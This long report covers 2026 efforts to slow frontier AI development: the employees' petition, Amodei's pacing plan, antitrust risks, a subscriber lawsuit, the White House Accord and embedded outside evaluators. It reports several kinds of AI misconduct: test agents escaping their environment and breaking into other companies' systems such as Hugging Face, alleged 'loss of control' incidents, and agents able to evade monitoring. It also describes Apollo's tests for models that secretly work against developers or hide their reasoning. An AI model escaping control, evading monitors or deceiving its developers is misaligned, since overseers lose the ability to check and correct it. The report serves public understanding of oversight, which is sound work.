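Later that month OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

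The petition therefore asked only for the ability to slow down. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the employees' petition, while Meta declined to comment, Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

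The signers held different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity could survive only by coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive.

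John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, valued the petition for creating common knowledge. Many researchers may already have thought coordination might become necessary, but after the petition each knew that the others thought so too. Schulman also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further and said that companies had to slow down now. He cited the growing speed at which AI was helping to build better AI and the July incident at OpenAI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet.

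Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He now thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

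1. Each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

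The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains what the second step might involve. Companies could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Companies could also limit the computing power used in training, the kinds of training, or the use of AI to improve AI.

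The first step would supply the evidence needed for the second. Amodei still thought regulating all US frontier developers would be the most effective way to slow down, because regulation would also cover companies that refused to cooperate. He wanted companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime because laws are slow to arrive, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

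### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither statement fully endorsed the plan.

Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a much weaker idea than Amodei's, because an unreleased model can still help its developer build the next one. Delaying its release would therefore do little about the danger that worried Amodei most.

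Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that the three men endorsed "variations" on Amodei's request. None of these statements included the common limit on speed that the second step requires.

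Before the essay appeared, Hassabis had called for an international standards body to help set protocols for new models. Gold reported in July that Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea. Such a body could have been a place to negotiate the second step. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that by mid-September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been working together for several weeks. But the standards body seems not to have been created. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) opened *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with an account of progress that mentioned embedded evaluators and an accord with the White House, but no new body.

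### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output are among the few kinds that courts treat as illegal per se, without considering the justification.

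If three cement makers agree to produce less, the price of cement rises, and a court will not accept the defence that less building improves the countryside. AI developers sell access to their models and compete largely by improving them. If they agree to improve them more slowly, customers may get less for their money than they would under competition. Felstead notes that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as a restriction of output would find it illegal per se, even if the companies' fears were sincere.

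Safety might not be an adequate defence under the rule of reason either. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an association of engineers argued that it had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work because cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court rejected this because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition leads to better results. Felstead thinks judges are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

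He allows that they might be more lenient towards AI, because a catastrophe would harm people who never did business with the companies. But a developer could confirm this only by risking years in court. Successful plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5 percent less to each of 10 million customers, they would together lose $120 million in a year, and the companies could owe $360 million.

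### Sharing findings and agreeing on speed

The legal risk depends on how the companies design a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which has several versions. A developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who also pause work on similar models until the developers have dealt with the danger.

| Version | What binds the companies | Antitrust risk |
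|---|---|---|
| Each pauses when it thinks best | Public pressure only | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which decides when they pause | The contracts with the auditor | Intermediate |
| All sign a pausing agreement | Promises to one another | High |

Even in the second version, one company's failed test holds back its competitors' products. Felstead's most troubling point is that the features that would make a pause work are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. These features include firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for defectors. The banks' climate alliance had the same problem, since its best legal defence was its lack of power over its members.

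Cooperation on safety research is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to delay releases. According to Holland & Knight, a court would view companies very differently if they invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Suppose one developer discovers that a training method teaches models to deceive their testers, and warns two competitors. All three may then delay their next model to fix the fault, each deciding for itself. If they instead promise one another to release nothing before March, the delay may be just as long, but it results from an agreement about output.

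The boundary is less clear in practice. A company that warns its rivals about a fault may also mention when it plans to release its next model, which could help all of them slow down without fear of falling behind. A court could treat this exchange as evidence of an agreement, especially if the companies then acted alike.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, protects joint research and development, including testing and the exchange of research information, along with some joint production and the setting of technical standards. Courts must judge such ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the federal antitrust authorities in time, anyone who sues successfully can recover only actual losses, rather than three times that amount.

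A shared laboratory for safety tests could fit the Act well. But the Act's definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information or the venture's results. A promise by each developer to slow its own work on capabilities would probably fall outside the Act. Holland & Knight therefore describes the protection as only partial.

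### Ways to make coordination lawful

Amodei asked for a narrow waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought it would help if the US government mediated those conversations, but said the government didn't need to take part, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A federal agency could grant a waiver by promising not to sue, but state attorneys general and private customers could still sue. Only Congress can exempt the companies from suits by all three.

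A less ambitious option is for regulators to issue new guidance. Felstead wants it to explain when a court should apply the rule of reason to a pausing arrangement. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have already opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety work. Guidance does not bind courts, so it would probably help developers exchange safety findings more than it would help them pause together.

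Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified level of capability, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But when he wrote in June, he saw no sign that such a law was imminent.

The government could also convene the companies and limit their discussions to safety. That would make it harder for them to discuss prices or release dates privately, but an official's presence does not make an agreement legal. In a 1940 case about oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, the Supreme Court said that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave no immunity. Companies face less legal risk when they jointly ask the government to act, as their employees did in the July petition, because antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together.

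Felstead opposes any general exemption for AI companies, because the industry is already concentrated and a safety agreement could become cover for ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go further and call the request for an exemption a ruse. But they too want safety talks, and they propose a structure for them.

All these routes need some government help, and President Trump's first reaction was hostile. Within days of the essay, he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

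### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 14 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, Lehane spoke of the three companies' joint work. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

The plaintiffs allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make a subscription less valuable. They seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement. Their complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' responses as the acceptance.

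They also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him, arguing that it proves the companies knew their conduct might be illegal and that going ahead without one proves intent. If courts accepted that reasoning, a company that openly asked for permission would be worse off than one that kept quiet. Developers would then have a reason to coordinate in private, where nobody could check that they were talking only about safety.

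Public statements may be too vague to prove an agreement. Altman endorsed pacing in general and Musk did not expect research to slow, so their replies set no common limit. The talks Lehane described might matter more, depending on what the companies discussed. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. No ruling in the case has been reported.

The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies controlled its safety through private agreements. He objects to companies making such decisions among themselves, and a statute would largely address that concern.

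### Who would gain from a slower race?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic would benefit from its own proposal, because heavy regulation could eliminate newcomers. The New Indian Express adds that the economist George Stigler considered regulatory capture the norm.

Anthropic had addressed part of this in a legislative proposal that accompanied Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the proposal would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These thresholds would exempt most startups but not Anthropic.

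Those thresholds do not help a company that is already large but still behind. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, with the leader at 100 and a challenger at 80. If a rule limits both to 10 percent growth a year, they reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the challenger can never overtake. If the rule limits only models above 100, the challenger can catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan, the firm that is behind likewise races until it draws level, so pacing need not protect the leader.

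Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares The American Conservative's distrust of Anthropic's motives, but he worries that the state will demand too little of the incumbents, not that it will do too much for them. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he does not think the industry can be left to restrain itself, because Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a model for embedded evaluators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

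Amodei largely conceded Karpf's point in November. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. States could adopt stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied with the law could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness.

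### What if China keeps going?

Axios reports that many American developers and officials fear that slowing down would give the lead to China, whose freely downloadable models are catching up. Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" in response to Amodei's essay.

Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would restrict its access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, protect American models better against theft, and stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei says, so he finds the objection weaker.

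These measures could make the essay's third step harder. The New Indian Express points out that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which greater fear of a catastrophe, rather than a shortage of chips, makes the trailing player stop sprinting. Romero reports that China's *Global Times* has already described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Export controls may make a slowdown safer for the United States while giving China less reason to join it.

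### Could the companies slow down by themselves?

Anthropic could slow down on its own if Amodei believes AI is advancing too fast. Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's sale of shares. Anthropic argued in June that a company pausing alone changes which companies are ahead but creates no wider process for deciding what to do. Amodei also does not want a complete halt, because he wants AI's benefits, does not want authoritarian states to take the lead and believes that developers can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that.

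In November Anthropic took two smaller steps on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later models. It also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the 14 days are far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

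In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI developers to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver needs to stop, and likens Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

The 14-day waiting period also looks short by Amodei's own standard, since he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might reach a critical level after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months. The real delays would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

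Anthropic took its steps alone, which is a legal advantage. If OpenAI saw them and independently decided to introduce its own waiting period, the two companies would be acting alike without an agreement, which antitrust law generally permits. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't sign a contract either; each slows down because it can see that the other has. Visible steps like these could therefore achieve some of what a formal agreement would, if each company can trust what it sees.

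## The White House Accord and outside evaluators

A developer can see when a rival delays a release, but not what the rival is doing with its unreleased models. If the rival grants access, an outside evaluator can find out. On 12 September 2026, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. On 29 September, six companies promised the White House that outsiders would check their safety controls.

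### What the six companies signed

President Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for SpaceXAI. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. Nvidia was included mainly because it supplies the other companies' chips. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign the accord, though both signed the White House commitments of 2023.

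The Accord has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
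3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Suppose a model under test finds a way onto the open internet, as models at several of these companies have done. The controls should raise an alarm, and the internal team should work out how the model escaped and whether the alarm came in time. The evaluator should look for other ways out, and the board committee should make sure the company closes them.

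The Accord improves on the 2023 pledges, which nobody was responsible for checking, but it still leaves a great deal to the companies. Business Standard notes that it establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to work out standards. The evaluator reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the findings, send them to the government, or stop work on a model it cannot fix. The Accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

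The evaluator's task is also limited to checking compliance, that is, whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a company intends to review one in every thousand actions its AI agents take, and does so, the control is operating as intended even if that is far too few.

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. Alex Pascal, who studies technology and society at the Berkman Klein Center, was unimpressed. He said that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories accepted that turning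 the four layers into law might eventually make sense.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies and set the first deadlines, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its board committee to meet and review compliance. A company may therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to check. The White House called the standards "internal", which suggests that each company can write its own.

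### What could make a company comply

The task force can ask difficult questions and announce missed deadlines, but the Accord gives it no power to punish anyone. Its influence probably comes mainly from the government's other powers over these companies.

In June Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary pre-release review of frontier models (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). ARI, which campaigns for federal AI legislation, says the administration is in practice "regularly preventing" releases on criteria it has not specified. This is an advocate's account of an informal process and is hard to verify. If it is accurate, developers have a strong reason to keep officials content, because a few weeks' delay could cost a leading developer far more than the $3 million maximum fine in New York's law. But a company that doesn't know the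 criteria can't tell whether better safety work will meet them or whether officials want something else.

The government also decides which advanced chips American companies may export. That gives it power over Nvidia, but much less over the developers that buy the chips and train the models.

Public opinion probably did more to bring about the Accord. Trump had called fears about AI a hoax earlier in September. Eastland reports that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter safeguards, and congressional elections were five weeks away. The task force set its dates a month after the vote, which suggests the administration remained interested after the campaign.

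State governments can also apply pressure. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Such a suit gives a company good reason to show that outsiders are examining its controls, regardless of what it promised the president.

### How an evaluation works

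Evaluators usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. Some test what it can do, such as finding flaws in software. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The developer fixes the problems they find, and everyone tests again before the developer decides whether to release the model.

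The results are hard to interpret. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much about a model beyond the settings in which researchers test it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford University, said that each step from a single model to a group of interacting agents adds sources of variation.

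This is one reason to embed evaluators. An evaluator who receives a finished model shortly before release can see only how it behaves in tests. An embedded evaluator can also examine how the developer trained it, what it did when employees used it, and which alarms it set off. They can also study models that the developer uses internally and may never release.

Until recently, developers kept more control over outside evaluations. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, and had the final say over what appeared there.

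### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic gave six people from METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, company hardware, desks and access to internal systems. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six may not share what they learn, even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

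Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks a removal is excessive, it can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Readers who know about the dispute can then give the report less weight.

METR won better terms than Anthropic first wanted to give. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets.

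Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans an intermediate arrangement in which evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. The evaluators with the least access will therefore need permission to publish, even though they pose the smallest threat to trade secrets.

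### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations, and said they also supported its commitments under the Accord. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Each assessor has its own agreed scope and access.

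| Evaluator | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No access to model design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Talks freely only with employees OpenAI has approved |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
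| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

(In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.)

Apollo's task is the most fully described. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining their developers, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that models have not tried it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a lack of recorded attempts proves little if a model can hide what it is doing.

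OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. The rules are stricter for information Apollo learns in conversation. If an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo cannot publish this unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

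Employees who aren't on the approved list can contact Apollo, but Apollo must then involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. She also told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

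The nuclear industry shows why this restriction could matter. INPO's inspectors knew that Peach Bottom had bad management, but it was engineers working at the plant who revealed that operators slept on shift. An employee may well say nothing to an evaluator if the company has to know about the conversation.

OpenAI's recent dismissals could make employees even more cautious. In October it fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes that. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

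Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't independent if its subject decides much of what investigators can examine. Mowshowitz welcomes the work and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but points out that none of the four partners will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It plans a second, broader assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

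### What evaluators have found

Evaluators have been most clearly useful at finding flaws in safeguards. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In July and August, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood did the same at OpenAI and found several ways agents could have evaded monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its live safeguards, but the researchers have not verified the fixes.

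Under the terms of the OpenAI exercise, the company received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could not disclose where OpenAI had made cuts. Readers of the summary could learn that the monitoring had weaknesses but could not judge how serious they were.

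Evaluators have also publicly disagreed with a developer's reasoning. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research was low. METR (2026) reviewed that section of the report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. The exchange resembled peer review, except that readers could see the original criticism.

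On 5 November, after about 11 weeks of working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees, METR estimated that scores on an index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Those answers came from informal polls and interviews, so they are much weaker evidence than the test scores.

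Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this study began well before the company's programme of embedded evaluators and was separate from it. The study still shows what deep access can add. The acceleration is clear only when researchers include Anthropic's unreleased models, so nobody outside the company could have measured it properly.

Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic removed a lot from the report, including some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

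McCandlish's argument is plausible, since the facts that would let the public judge the danger could also help a rival increase it. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. Letting a second evaluator or a government examiner read the full version would help, because they could check the reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

Some investigations have been too short. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from another non-profit then investigated on site for six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, said these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

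### Can the evaluators be trusted?

A company that chooses its evaluator can avoid a harsh one, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic says it wants evaluators with expertise, independence, deep access and freedom to publish. It defines independence as having no stake in the company and not depending on it for money or operations.

METR meets the financial part of this test better than the operational part. It is funded by donations and takes no money from the companies whose models it evaluates or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. But it accepts model access and free computing credits, known as tokens, which it also uses for its own research. It could not do this kind of work without Anthropic's cooperation.

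In September the writer Kevin Bass also questioned the donations, alleging that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help to fund foundations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without verifying it. If Bass is right, METR's supporters would have more to give when Anthropic's value rises.

Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit. That answers the suggestion that he profits, but not the concern that a foundation's budget might depend on Anthropic's success. METR's other backers include Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and in August METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months. Having several large donors makes it easier for an evaluator to risk offending one of them.

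METR's record is a better guide to its independence than its list of donors. Its critical review of Anthropic's risk report is hard to explain if METR wanted to protect the company. The November study is weaker evidence, because news that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast could alarm the public and still please investors shortly before the company sold its shares.

Other critics suspect the opposite bias. Many safety evaluators have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its supporters often favour slowing AI down. Eastland reports that these ties had nearly made outside evaluation unacceptable to the Trump administration. An evaluator could in principle be both too kind to Anthropic and too pessimistic about AI, but the first bias would make its reports on Anthropic more reassuring and the second less. Using several evaluators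 with different backers would make either bias easier to detect.

Staffing creates a similar problem. METR employs people who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know where to look, but they may also have friends or future employers among the people they examine. The pool of experts is so small that evaluators would lose much of their competence under a rule against hiring from developers.

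Goodfire's position differs from the others' because it will help OpenAI find faults in models during training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may make the models safer, but it is poorly placed to judge models it helps to build.

Developers also have to trust evaluators with their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they got no sensitive information, but the attacks show that attackers could use an evaluator to get into every company it examines.

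### Is outside assessment "pseudoscience"?

David Sacks, Trump's former chief adviser on AI, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Evaluators accept part of this criticism. Mallen and Reuel both say that tests predict real-world behaviour poorly, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But evaluators who say when they can't reach a conclusion are following good scientific practice.

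The charge also fits some kinds of evaluation much better than others. The methods fall well short of supporting an assurance that a model will never deceive anyone. But when a researcher finds a way past a monitoring system, the developer can repeat the attack to see whether it works. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed came with a margin of error, and according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming their beliefs.

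Developers test their own models with the same immature methods. If those methods are unreliable, a company's assurance that its model is safe is no more scientific than METR's, and the company has more to gain from a favourable result. The weakness Sacks identifies is therefore a reason to improve evaluation and to trust no single test, but not a reason to leave testing to developers.

### Private regulators with a public licence

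Gillian Hadfield, who wrote the 2019 paper on responsible AI development with Askell and Brundage, has long worked on a more ambitious role for private evaluators. She and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Every developer must hire one of these regulators, which choose their own methods and compete for customers. The government withdraws the licence of any regulator that fails to achieve the required results.

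Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that the market is meant to attract private money and talent to regulating AI. A private regulator that invented a cheaper way to catch deceptive models would win customers. A government agency would have less incentive to look for one and would struggle to match private salaries for the people who could find it.

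| | The Accord | A regulatory market |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what counts as safe enough? | Each company | The government |
| Must a developer take part? | No | Yes |
| Who may examine a developer? | Anyone independent whom it chooses | A licensed regulator it chooses |
| What can the examiner do? | Report to the board | Make rules and enforce them |
| What happens to a lax examiner? | Nothing | It loses its licence |

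In both systems the developer chooses its examiner, so both could reward leniency. A regulatory market relies on the threat of losing the licence to prevent this. Suppose a private regulator could save 2 a year by making its checks less thorough, and its licence is worth 20 in future profits. Being lenient is profitable if the government has less than a 10 percent chance of catching it each year. If leniency also attracts enough new customers to earn the regulator another 2 a year, the government needs at least a 20 percent chance of catching it each year.

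Carelessness in a regulator is hard to detect when the most important result is the absence of a catastrophe. A careless regulator could have the same record as a careful one for years. The government would need something it could measure more often, such as how many planted attempts to evade monitoring a developer detects. METR's attacks on monitoring systems already come close to such a test, although nobody has agreed on a passing score.

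The market would also need firms that sell evaluations. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but as ARI warns, a healthy market does not exist yet. ARI proposes that government examiners keep some of the work permanently, even after private firms take over the rest. Officials who still examined models themselves could repeat a private firm's tests and notice if its results were too generous, but only if the government could recruit and keep enough people who understand frontier models.

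Hadfield also proposes a registry that would help with either design. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they trained and tested them and what risks they know about. Companies that buy access to a model would have to check that it was registered, so the government could quickly take a dangerous model off the market by suspending its registration. Officials would also learn some of what developers now remove from evaluators' public reports.

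Congress could make the Accord's four layers compulsory, as the signatories suggested it might. The law would then bind developers that did not sign and let the government punish a company that hired no auditor. But if the law only repeated the Accord's current text, each developer would still choose its own auditor and decide what the auditor should check.

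## Agreements between states: the Montreal Protocol and plans for AI

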